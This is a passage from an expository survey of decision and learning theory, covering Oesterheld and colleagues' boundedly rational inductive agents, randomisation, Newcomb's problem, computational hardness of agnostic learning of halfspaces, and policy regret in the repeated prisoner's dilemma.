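| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | safe | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | safe | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | safe | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | risky | 0 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 | safe | 0.5 |

The bold hypothesis next accumulates enough to win in rounds 56, 677 and about 8,200. It fails by 0.9 in every test, so its record falls without limit. After 10,000 rounds, the agent has chosen the risky option five times and earned 4,997.5 points, compared with 5,000 for always choosing the safe option.

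Each hypothesis's allowances have to add up to infinity, because a good hypothesis may do badly by chance in its early tests and need more tests. The allowances also have to shrink, because the agent's total overestimate can be as large as the virtual money it has handed out, but no larger. Here it has handed out about 5.9 units after 10,000 rounds, so its average overestimate is below 0.0006 per round.

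Oesterheld told Filan (2023) in a podcast interview that an important difference from logical induction is how much can be lost by testing a strategy. In logical induction, the market can give an unproven trader a tiny budget and see whether it grows, with almost no effect on prices. An agent that wants to know whether advice to exercise more is good has to follow it, so it will sometimes follow terrible advice, however long it has been learning. That is tolerable if each mistake loses at most one round's reward, as the theory assumes, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that could make a fatal choice.

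### Betting on pi

The theory gives no way to judge a single bet about pi, so Oesterheld and colleagues turn the first problem into a series. In round t, the agent can bet on digit number 2ᵗ or take a sure amount x that varies by round. By round 332, the digit is close to the 10¹⁰⁰th. Suppose x alternates between 0.6 and 0.2. On average, always taking the sure amount earns 0.4, always betting earns 0.5, and betting only when x is 0.2 earns 0.55.

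The ban on overestimating doesn't by itself affect the agent's choices, since an agent can choose badly and give correspondingly low estimates. But one hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. That promise is always kept, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate is at least x.

We next add hypotheses that always recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 1/2, such as 0.49. If the agent can't tell which digits will be 1, each test of the 0.49 hypothesis adds 0.01 to its record on average, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting these hypotheses too. (A hypothesis that promised exactly 1/2 could have a run of bad luck long enough to justify some rejections.) The agent's estimates must then approach at least 0.6 in rounds where x is 0.6 and at least 0.5 in rounds where x is 0.2. Since it can't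 overestimate, it must earn at least 0.55 on average. It can do that only if, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, it bets when x is 0.2 and takes the sure 0.6 otherwise.

Oesterheld and colleagues make "can't tell" precise by defining randomness relative to a time bound. A sequence of payoffs is random with mean 1/2 if no rule that runs within the bound can pick out, in advance, an infinite set of rounds whose average payoff differs from 1/2. The sequence 010101… isn't random, because the rule "every second round" picks out only 1s. The definition also allows means that change from round to round. If an option's payoffs are random in this sense and a fast program can compute the means, the agent learns to earn at least the average of those means.

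The payoffs must look random to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to test. If it could recognise the digits that are 0, it could test the bet only on those and make good advice look bad. It isn't known whether anyone can guess the nth digit of pi better than chance in fewer than about n steps. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a different definition of randomness, in which a sequence of fair bits is random if no gambler who computes bets within the time bound can turn a fixed stake into unlimited winnings.

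A simpler theorem applies when a fast program can find an option in each round and compute a lower bound on its payoff. The agent then learns to earn at least the average of those bounds. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the safe option guarantees 1/2, so the agent must take it in nearly every round. The theorem also implies that the agent avoids Dutch books in the long run if the agent can always walk away.

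### A little slower than the class

The auction takes little work beyond running the hypotheses, since the agent only has to find the highest bid and update some balances, whereas a logical inductor has to search for prices that balance all its traders' orders. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to t² in round t, the agent can run in time t² · q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes, as long as it grows without limit. The agent needs the extra factor because it has to keep adding hypotheses to the auction.

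No agent can remove this factor. Suppose an agent ran within the same time bound as the hypotheses it covers. One of those hypotheses could then run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent will not choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its estimate was below 1, but could never test it, because testing means choosing what the hypothesis recommends. The agent would therefore fail to cover it. The proof by Oesterheld and colleagues requires only that, in infinitely many rounds, the agent has at least two options and its estimate is below 1.

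A learner that predicts bits has the same problem with a predictor that always guesses the opposite, but the result here is more encouraging because the agent needs only slightly more running time than the strategies it is compared with. However, such an agent takes extremely long to consider most of those strategies. If the number of hypotheses in the auction grows like log₂ log₂ t, where t is the number of rounds, the agent has fewer than five after a billion rounds and needs about 10³⁰⁸ rounds to reach ten.

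### Must a rational agent flip coins?

This theory conflicts directly with regret in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. External regret is calculated as if the risky option were worth 1 in every round where the agent chose the safe one. An agent that always plays safe earns T/2 over T rounds, so its regret is T/2.

No deterministic agent does much better by this measure. An agent that plays safe in a share s of the rounds earns s/2 per round. Always playing safe would have earned 1/2, and always playing risky is scored at s. The agent's regret per round is therefore max(1/2, s) − s/2, which is never below 1/4. Alternating between the options achieves 1/4, but the agent then earns only half as much as one that always plays safe.

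A learner can achieve no regret if it can flip a coin that the predictor cannot foresee. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program with its own coin. If the agent plays risky with probability p, the risky option is worth 1 − p on average. At p = 1/2 both options are worth 1/2, so the agent has no regret. But the agent would earn more at p = 1/4, where it gets 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5625 per round. Its regret would then be 0.1875 per round, because the risky option would be worth 0.75. A no-regret learner that settles on a fixed mixture must give up these extra earnings.

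Oesterheld and colleagues give a starker example. Let p now be the probability that the agent chooses option A. The reward for option A is 1/4 + p/2, and the reward for option B is p/4 higher.

| Probability of choosing A | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent's reward and its regret both rise with p. To minimise regret, it has to choose the policy with the lowest reward, because that policy also makes the forgone option worth less. The paper concludes that rationality can't require an agent to randomise to keep its regret low.

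Part of this criticism applies only to external regret. Under policy regret, which takes the predictor's response into account, an agent that always chooses A and a deterministic agent that always plays safe in the adversarial offer both have no regret. But policy regret requires a definite answer to what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, which the theory was designed not to need.

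There is still a good case for randomising. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that almost any artificial agent can do it in practice, because an adversary would need the program's code, the exact state of the machine and every detail of inputs such as video to predict the outcome. They object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on a source of randomness that an agent might lack. A predictor could also penalise randomising, for instance by emptying every box when it foresees a coin flip. But random testing would remove the bias that made promises necessary, just as random assignment removes bias in a medical trial.

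In *Why Be Random?* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Icard argues that there are essentially two compelling reasons to randomise. The first is that the best option an agent knows of may involve randomising. The second is that a random device provably helps an agent with a finite memory, even if working out the best course of action takes it no effort. Wilson's decision-maker, for example, leaves an end state only with a small probability. To leave as rarely without randomising, it would have to count contrary signals, which takes more memory states.

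Icard's first reason fits the theory of promises and tests quite well. Suppose the adversarial offer had a third option, spinning a wheel that lands on risky a quarter of the time. If the predictor had to spin a wheel of its own, this option would be a lottery worth 0.5625 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents learn to earn at least the mean of any such lottery if a fast program can compute it. The agent would therefore do better than one that always played safe, and it would choose the wheel because of the reward.

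### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take only that box. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about, and recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change their contents. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it will take that action, and recommends taking the opaque box alone.

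A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take one box. If the predictor is always right, a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000 (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) always delivers that amount. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $1,001,000 delivers only $1,000 whenever the agent tests it. A defender of causal decision theory would object that the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the one box. This doesn't affect the criterion, which counts only rewards that the agent received. Oesterheld complained to Filan that the idea behind Nash equilibrium is already built into regret, but the verdict of evidential decision theory is built into his own criterion in much the same way.

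The verdict also depends on whether the predictor foresees the agent's tests. If the predictor knew only the agent's usual habit, it would leave the million in place when the agent occasionally took both boxes as a test. Those tests would pay $1,001,000, which would support the two-box hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result by Bell and others. Learners that estimate a value for each action can settle only on policies that still look best once the environment predicts them, and those policies may not earn the most.

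Aryal and colleagues study an agent that considers a set of possible environments, without assigning probabilities to all of them, and chooses the option with the highest expected reward in the worst case. In their experiments, it found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperformed agents built on classical decision theories. It needs a model of the type of environment it faces, whereas the auction uses only the rewards. So far it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over from one round to the next.

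Two agents that learn by promises and tests can also play against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who defects is sure to get at least 0.25, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both agents will earn at least this much on average. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0.25, there is a pair of boundedly rational inductive agents whose play settles as close to it as one likes. The pattern could be constant cooperation, or taking turns to defect, which gives each player 0.5 on average.

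In one construction for constant cooperation, both agents might estimate 0.5 in every round and nearly always cooperate, so neither overestimates. A shared random signal picks rare rounds in which one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis tested in such a round earns at most 0.25, less than it promised. Hypotheses that recommend defecting therefore never build up a good record, even though the agents care only about the current round. No-regret learners, by contrast, always end up defecting.

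The proof relies on agents designed for each other, so it doesn't predict how two separately designed agents would play. Oesterheld told Filan that exact copies would learn to cooperate, because a hypothesis that recommends defection wins both auctions and earns only the payoff for mutual defection. Cooperation breaks down if hypotheses can defect independently, for example by basing their recommendation on a pixel that their own agent sees. In his experiments the agents generally learned to defect, though he used simple hypotheses that did not try to coordinate. He was unsure whether cooperation could arise without fine-tuning.

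### Short sight and long waits

Like the theorems on logical induction, these guarantees hold only in the limit. The waiting time depends heavily on the allowances. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. If hypotheses start with nothing, the tenth on the list needs more than 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5, and the hundredth needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. Their conditions also permit an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), which cuts the waits to about 660 rounds and 6.3 million rounds. But the agent would hand out about 3,300 units in the first million rounds instead of 24, and hypotheses with bad advice could spend most of them.

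The agent is also short-sighted by design. If taking a blue box gives the agent a high reward today but lowers its rewards for the next thousand rounds, the agent should still take it. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that the auction could pay each winner a discounted sum of later rewards as they arrive. A hypothesis with a plan for the next hundred rounds would then risk being outbid halfway through, which would ruin the plan. It would have to bid less from the start to account for that risk, so the agent might never try the plan. Oesterheld had not analysed this version in detail.

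Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe a market that handles longer plans differently. It belongs to a family of learning algorithms descended from John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid for the right to act. In each round the winner pays its bid to the previous winner, collects the reward from its own action, and then receives the next winner's bid. A program whose action earns no reward can therefore still profit if it leaves a more valuable state for the next winner to buy. At equilibrium, each program should bid what the current state is worth. This depends on competition, because if only one program detects that a state has become valuable, it can buy it with a low bid, and the program that produced the state gets little. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose the market but don't prove that it meets a long-term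 version of the criterion.

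## Learning labels when the best simple rule is hard to find

The auction and the logical inductor compete with a class of strategies by running them, adding more over time. If the class is very large, a learner needs a quicker way to find a good strategy. Computer scientists have studied this search mostly in classification, where the learner sees examples with yes-or-no labels and then labels new ones. In some classes, every rule takes a fraction of a second to apply, but no fast learner can compete with the best rule unless some standard assumptions in cryptography are false.

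Early theory mostly assumed that some rule in a known class labels every example correctly. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, dropped this assumption. The true rule might then be too complicated to learn, so they measured the learner against a "touchstone class" instead. The learner draws examples independently from a fixed but unknown source and returns a rule h. With probability at least 1 − δ, this rule must satisfy

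error(h) ≤ lowest error of any rule in the touchstone class + ε,

where a rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. The touchstone class is a comparison class, and ε limits the regret per new example. The setting is *realizable* if some rule in the class is always right, and *agnostic* if there may be no such rule.

The number of examples the learner needs depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold on a line labels a number "yes" if it is at or above some cut-off. Thresholds can give a single number either label, but none can label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no", so their VC dimension is 1 even though there are infinitely many of them. A halfspace is a similar rule for several inputs, which it labels "yes" if their weighted sum reaches a cut-off.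 With n inputs, the VC dimension of halfspaces is n + 1.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, learning a class of VC dimension d requires d/ε examples in the realizable setting and d/ε² in the agnostic one. For halfspaces with 100 inputs and ε = 0.05, that is about 2,000 and 40,000 examples, so a shortage of data is not the main obstacle.

Computation is a bigger problem. In the realizable setting, linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that fits all the examples. Kearns and colleagues showed that in the agnostic setting, a learner that must return a rule from the touchstone class in effect has to find the one with the fewest mistakes. For example, suppose the learner draws at random from a list of 200 labelled examples and ε is 0.004. Each mistake on the list adds 0.005 to a rule's error, so the learner can't return a rule with even one more mistake than the minimum. Kearns and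 colleagues also gave evidence that finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is infeasible even for conjunctions, which are rules such as "A and B and not C".

### Answering with a rule from outside the class

The learner may do better if it can answer with rules outside the touchstone class. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has (an income and savings) or (a house and a pension) or (a guarantor and a clean record). This is a three-term DNF formula, an "or" of three "and"s. Even if a learner knows that some formula of this kind is always right, finding one that fits the examples is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, by Pitt and Valiant, shows that even with two terms, learning is infeasible under a standard assumption if the answer must have the same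 form.

We can rewrite the lender's rule as 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses that must all be true. Each clause takes one condition from each bracket, such as "an income or a house or a guarantor". An applicant who satisfies a whole bracket makes all eight clauses true, because every clause includes a condition from that bracket. An applicant who fails all three brackets lacks at least one condition from each, so the clause made up of those missing conditions is false.

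1. List every clause with up to three conditions. If the lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 9,920 clauses.
2. For each approved applicant in the examples, cross out every clause that is false of that applicant.
3. Approve a new applicant if all the remaining clauses are true.

The learner never removes the eight correct clauses, so it never approves anyone the lender would reject. At first it may reject some people the lender would approve, but this becomes rare as it removes the wrong clauses.

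The learner uses less computation but needs more data. If it could search all of the roughly 4 × 10²⁸ three-term formulas, about 1,400 examples would be enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. For the larger class of clause lists, the same kind of bound gives about 138,000 examples. The method also depends on the realizable setting, because a single applicant approved by mistake can make the learner cross out a correct clause.

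### Noisy halfspaces

Letting a learner use rules that aren't halfspaces doesn't seem to help much with noisy halfspaces. *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds*, by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, considers rules that compare a polynomial of a fixed degree with a cut-off. It is NP-hard to distinguish lists on which some halfspace labels 99% of the examples correctly from lists on which no such polynomial rule labels more than 51% correctly.

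This result still covers only learners whose answers must take a restricted form. Daniely (2015) writes in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* that it is unclear how to use NP-hard problems to prove that learning is hard when the learner may return any fast program. Theorists therefore rely on other problems that seem hard, many of them from cryptography.

Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proved one of the strongest results of this kind. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and the assumption is that approximating its shortest vectors takes nearly exponential time. If so, no polynomial-time learner for halfspaces with M inputs can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/poly(M), which is barely better than guessing. This holds even if the best halfspace has an error of only

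exp(−(log M)^(1−c)), for a constant c between 0 and 1.

For c = 1/2 and a million inputs, this formula gives an error of about 2.4%. The theorem concerns large M and doesn't specify the constants, so the figure only indicates the scale. Fast methods work if the best halfspace's error is at most about (log M)/M, or 0.0014% for a million inputs.

The hard examples in the proof are points that look like ordinary Gaussian noise in every direction except one, which is secret. Along that direction, the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, labelled alternately yes and no. Anyone who knows the direction can label nearly all the points correctly. Without it, the labels look random, and a fast learner that did noticeably better than chance would give a fast method for the lattice problem.

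A halfspace can separate alternating layers if its inputs include powers and products of the coordinates. For example, suppose three layers at x = 0, 1 and 2 are labelled no, yes, no. The rule that answers yes when 2x − x² is at least 0.75 labels all three correctly, and it is a halfspace when x and x² are separate inputs. More layers need higher powers and so more inputs. The best halfspace correctly labels the layers that contain nearly all the points and makes its few mistakes on the rest.

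Daniely had already reached much the same conclusion from the unrelated assumption that random systems of yes-or-no equations are hard to distinguish from systems in which nearly all the equations can hold at once. An algorithm that refuted one assumption would therefore still leave the other as evidence that noisy halfspaces are hard to learn.

Milder noise makes learning only somewhat easier. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) studies noise that flips each correct label with a probability that may vary from point to point but is never more than η. The paper assumes that *learning with errors* (LWE) takes nearly exponential time. LWE is the problem of telling slightly wrong linear equations in secret numbers from random equations. Under this assumption, no fast learner can guarantee an error below some constant fraction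 of η, even when the best halfspace is almost always right.

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a known algorithm gets within ε of the best halfspace's error in time M^(O(1/ε²)). This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. Tiegel shows that no algorithm can do much better under the lattice assumption. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends a similar limit to halfspaces with a cut-off of zero. Fast algorithms can still keep the error within a constant multiple of the best halfspace's, which may be good enough when that error is small.

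For other classes, learning can be infeasible even when a perfect rule exists. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) studies rules that depend on only a few of N yes-or-no inputs, when the learner isn't told which ones. If the learning with errors problem (LWE) takes nearly exponential time to solve, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee even slightly better predictions than guessing for every rule that depends on log₂ N inputs, whatever form its answer takes. Earlier hardness proofs for these rules used less widely studied assumptions, and several papers had listed the question as open.

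With a million inputs, such a rule depends on about 20 of them and can be written as a table with about a million rows. The obvious learner tries every set of 20 inputs, of which there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹. In general this takes time N^(O(log N)). Under a stronger version of the assumption, Vardi shows that no learner can reduce the exponent by much more than a factor of (log log N)². For a million inputs, that factor is about 19 and the exponent about 20, so the bound restricts learners little at this size, though it matters for much larger N.

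A learner with no regret on every sequence would also do well on independent examples, so these results rule out fast no-regret learners for the same classes. The experts algorithm's bound still holds, but the algorithm takes too long to run on so many rules.

### Examples chosen by an adversary

Learning can become harder still if the examples aren't independent. Suppose that points on a line arrive one at a time, and the learner labels each before seeing its true label, which is yes above some fixed cut-off and no below it. The learner can put its own cut-off anywhere between the highest no and the lowest yes so far. If the points are independent, it errs in round t only if the new point is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier point on the same side. At most two of the t points so far are the closest on their side, so the probability of an error is at most 2/t, and the learner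 makes fewer than 20 mistakes in 10,000 rounds on average.

An adversary could instead always pick the midpoint of the remaining gap and label it by a coin toss. Some threshold would fit all the labels, but every learner would make 5,000 mistakes on average. If there were only a million possible points, a learner that followed the majority of the surviving thresholds would make at most 19 mistakes, because the adversary would run out of gaps. On a continuous line it never runs out, so thresholds are not learnable against an adversary even though their VC dimension is 1.

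An adversary also makes computation harder. Hazan and Koren cite a 1990 result by Avrim Blum that, under cryptographic assumptions, some class of rules is easy to learn from independent examples but infeasible to learn online. Their algorithm uses an oracle that finds the best rule so far, which saves computation but requires many more rounds. With 10¹² rules and a target of 0.1 for regret per round, the plain experts algorithm needs about 1,400 rounds of 10¹² steps each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm with the oracle needs 100 million rounds of a few steps each. For noisy halfspaces, the oracle would have to solve an NP-hard problem in a single step.

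### When nature has limited time too

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the adversary with a nature whose computing time is limited. Nature draws a whole sequence of points from a random process, in which later points may depend on earlier ones in any way. There must be a program that turns random bits into the first t points within p(t) steps, where p is a polynomial. The learner knows p but not the program. The rule that determines the labels is fixed before nature draws the points.

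First suppose that the learner has a simulator that produces fresh sequences from the same process. For thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the learner can do the following.

1. Simulate 10,000 sequences and take one point from a random position in each.
2. Find every way in which a threshold could label these points, and keep one rule for each. There are 10,001 ways if all the points are different.
3. Run the weighted-experts algorithm on the rules kept.

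One of these rules agrees with the true threshold on every simulated point. It errs only if a real point falls in the same gap between simulated points as the true cut-off, which happens on average at most about twice in 10,000 rounds. In general, a class of VC dimension d can label N points in at most about Nᵈ ways, compared with 2ᴺ for unrestricted labelling, so the list stays short enough for regret to grow only like d log T.

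If the learner doesn't know the process, it can build a universal simulator that picks a program at random, favouring short ones, and runs it on random bits for the permitted time. If the shortest program for nature's process is K bits long, the simulator picks it with a probability of about 1/(K² · 2ᴷ). That fraction of the simulated points then comes from the right process. Up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

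d · log T + d · K² · 2ᴷ.

The second term doesn't grow with T, so a single algorithm has sublinear regret under every process that fits the time limit.

The adversary that kept halving the gap needed a fresh coin flip for every round. A K-bit program can't store 10,000 coin flips if K is much smaller than 10,000. The program could stretch a short seed into pseudorandom bits that no fast learner can predict, but the universal simulator sometimes picks the same program with the same seed, and its points then gather around the right cut-off.

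The bound guarantees nothing before roughly K² · 2ᴷ rounds, which is about 420 million for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁴ for a 100-bit program. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm whose bound has K in place of K² · 2ᴷ, but its running time is exponential in T.

The main algorithm also needs an oracle that, given any set of labelled points, finds a rule in the class that fits them if one exists. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in Tᵈ, where T is the number of rounds and d is the VC dimension, so it is practical only when d is low. With 10,000 rounds and halfspaces of 100 inputs, which have VC dimension 101, Tᵈ is 10⁴⁰⁴.

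The true labels must also follow a rule in the class. Voitovych and colleagues prove that without this assumption, a learner that sees only finitely many complete simulated sequences can have regret proportional to T, even for thresholds and with a perfect simulator. Suppose each point on the line has a permanent label, yes or no, chosen by its own coin flip. Each sequence starts at a random place, then moves left after a yes and right after a no, in steps that shrink quickly. Every yes in the sequence is then to the right of every no, so some threshold fits the sequence perfectly. But the simulated sequences visited other points, so the learner can only guess each new label.

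A learner that can simulate continuations of the current sequence avoids this problem, because the direction of the next simulated step shows the label of the current point. With a perfect simulator, a second algorithm has agnostic regret of at most about √(dT). It runs in polynomial time if it has an oracle that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, but finding that rule for halfspaces is the same NP-hard problem as before.

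The universal simulator can't provide such continuations efficiently if one-way functions exist, because it would have to find the programs and seeds that could have produced the sequence so far. A fast program can provide them for some simpler processes. In one example, each state of a system is an unknown matrix times the previous state, plus random noise. The method works even if the influence of early states never fades. Both algorithms require that the labelling rule doesn't change in response to the learner's predictions.

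## Playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who reacts

In a repeated game, the opponent's next move may depend on the learner's last one, whereas in classification the correct label doesn't depend on the learner's guess. As a result, the same play can have no regret by one measure and very high regret by another.

A learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the learner's previous move. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. The comparison class contains the two constant strategies, always cooperating and always defecting.

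| Learner | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed. The cooperator faced 100 cooperative moves and earned 300, but defecting against all of them would have earned 500, so its external regret is 200. The defector faced one cooperative move and 99 defections, and its external regret is 0 because neither constant strategy earns more than 104 against those moves. Policy regret is calculated by replaying the game from the start, with the opponent reacting to the new moves. The defector would then have earned 300 by always cooperating, so its policy regret is 196. If the class also included "cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect", which earns 302, the cooperator would have a policy regret of 2.

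De Farias and Megiddo point out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that learners minimising external regret learn to defect in this game. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting would have earned at least one point more than cooperating. The weighted-experts algorithm, with η set for 100 rounds, therefore cooperates with a probability below 9% after 50 rounds. Its updates don't account for the effect of its own defections on the opponent's later moves.

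Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, gave policy regret its name. Let uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the reward in round t after the moves x₁ to xₜ. Against constant actions y, the two measures are

external regret = max over y of Σ [uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)],

policy regret = max over y of Σ [uₜ(y, …, y) − uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)].

The first formula describes a player who somehow plays y in secret while the opponent keeps reacting to the original moves. Arora and colleagues add that a learner can cheat on this measure by finding an action that provokes the opponent into making every option equally bad. The learner's regret then stops growing, but it is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

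### An opponent who never forgives

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the learner may face either of two players. The grim player cooperates until the learner first defects, then defects forever. The contrary player cooperates in the first round. It then cooperates forever if the learner defected in that round, and defects forever otherwise.

Always cooperating earns 300 against the grim player, but a learner that opens with a defection can earn at most 104. Always defecting earns 500 against the contrary player, but a learner that opens by cooperating can earn at most 102. The learner must choose its first move without knowing which opponent it faces. Even if it cooperates on that move with the best probability, about one third, its expected policy regret against one of the two is at least 131. In longer games this figure grows in proportion to the number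 of rounds. Arora and colleagues proved more generally that for every learner, some opponent of this unforgiving kind forces linear policy regret.

The opening can also be much longer than one move. De Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent in matching pennies who plays at random for a while, then lets the learner win every round if the learner's opening moves matched a secret string. If the string is 20 moves long, the learner has about a one in a million chance of matching it, and the opponent's random play gives no clue to what it is. If the comparison class includes the strategy that opens with the right string, no learner can compete with it.

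### Opponents who forget

The learner can recover from a bad start if rewards depend only on its current move and the m moves before it. Arora and colleagues turn an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret by making it play in blocks. The algorithm picks an action, repeats it for a fixed number of rounds, and treats the average reward as the result of a single round.

Against tit-for-tat with blocks of 20 rounds, a block of cooperation averages 3 points per round if the previous block was cooperation and 2.85 if it was defection. A block of defection averages 1.2 after cooperation and 1 after defection. The algorithm that previously learned to defect now learns to cooperate, because in every round of a block except the first, the opponent is responding to the action played in that block.

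Short blocks give the previous action too much influence, and long ones leave too few blocks to learn from. Over T rounds, the best compromise is a block length of around T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of around T^(2/3). For two actions and an opponent who remembers one move, the main term of the bound is about 4.3 × T^(2/3), with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This term allows an average regret of 0.92 per round over 100 rounds, which is almost no guarantee, and 0.04 per round over a million.

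Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that no learner can improve on regret of T^(2/3) by more than logarithmic factors. In their main example there are two actions, the learner sees only its own reward, and it loses a point every time it changes action. The two rewards rise and fall together, but one is always higher, by 0.01 in a game of a million rounds. The learner cannot find out which action is better by staying with one. Ignoring constants, it needs 10,000 switches to find out, which lose it 10,000 points, and otherwise it loses about as much by playing the worse action. The proof lets rewards drift slowly over time, whereas the usual theory keeps them within fixed limits. With full feedback, switching costs alone force regret of only about √T, but an opponent who remembers two moves can force T^(2/3)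 again.

De Farias and Megiddo had already proposed an algorithm that plays in growing blocks, and its comparison class can include strategies that react to the opponent. Each time the algorithm selects a strategy, it follows that strategy for one round longer than the last time, and it records only what the strategy actually earned. In the long run, the algorithm earns as much as the best strategy in the class would have earned alone, provided that the opponent is "flexible", meaning that the average reward from following any given strategy in the class settles to a value that doesn't depend on what happened before.

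Tit-for-tat is flexible towards the two constant strategies. It is no longer flexible if the class also includes tit-for-tat, because two tit-for-tat players may cooperate for ever, defect for ever or take turns defecting, depending on their starting moves. So the guarantee can fail to cover even a two-state strategy facing a two-state opponent.

Even when a player's memory is limited, old moves can still affect its play. A player that remembers only the last round, but sees its own move as well as the learner's, can punish a single defection forever by cooperating only when both players cooperated in that round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, therefore require memory to fade. Given the last L rounds, earlier play may change the probability of a move by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. They compare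 the learner with strategies that react to the history of play, and prove that sublinear regret is impossible in general if either these strategies or the opponent have perfect recall. They also require that the comparison strategies not change too quickly over time.

These conditions are enough in principle, but the learner may need an oracle for a hard optimisation problem. Liu and colleagues' simplest efficient algorithm measures regret only for one-round deviations, and with two players it requires γ to be at most 1/8. Under that limit, an opponent who cooperates 47% of the time after one history can cooperate at most 53% of the time after another, which rules out anything resembling tit-for-tat. Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions if the opponent's strategy changes slowly and always gives every move some chance of being played. However, it has to keep track of every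 possible recent history, and there are about a million possible histories for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

Low policy regret does not guarantee a good outcome, either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment in which a player cannot keep both policy regret and external regret low. If the player's last two moves were the same, repeating that move earns 1/2 and changing it earns 1. If they were different, any move earns 0. Over T rounds, a player who never changes has no policy regret but an external regret of about T/2, and a player can keep external regret low only by earning almost nothing.

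The conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that react only slightly to any few recent moves, as weighted experts do, because both players then have low policy regret too. But in the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting. Their policy regret is still low because the definition used in this theorem counts only reactions to a limited number of recent moves, and a few rounds of cooperation would hardly change the other player's behaviour.

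### Machines that cannot count to 100

If both players have unlimited memory and know that the game lasts 100 rounds, cooperation breaks down. Each does better by defecting in round 100, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99, and so on back to the first round. The game theorist Abraham Neyman argued in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that limiting the complexity of strategies can make cooperation possible again, even if the limit is very high.

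For example, let both players be finite-state machines with 2 to 99 states, and let both play the grim strategy, which needs two. To cooperate 99 times and then defect, a machine would need 100 states, because it sees the opponent cooperate every time and so must be in a new state each round to keep count. A machine with 99 states can wait no later than round 99 to defect for the first time. It then earns 5 + 1 in the last two rounds, no more than the 3 + 3 from cooperating, so neither player can gain by changing machines.

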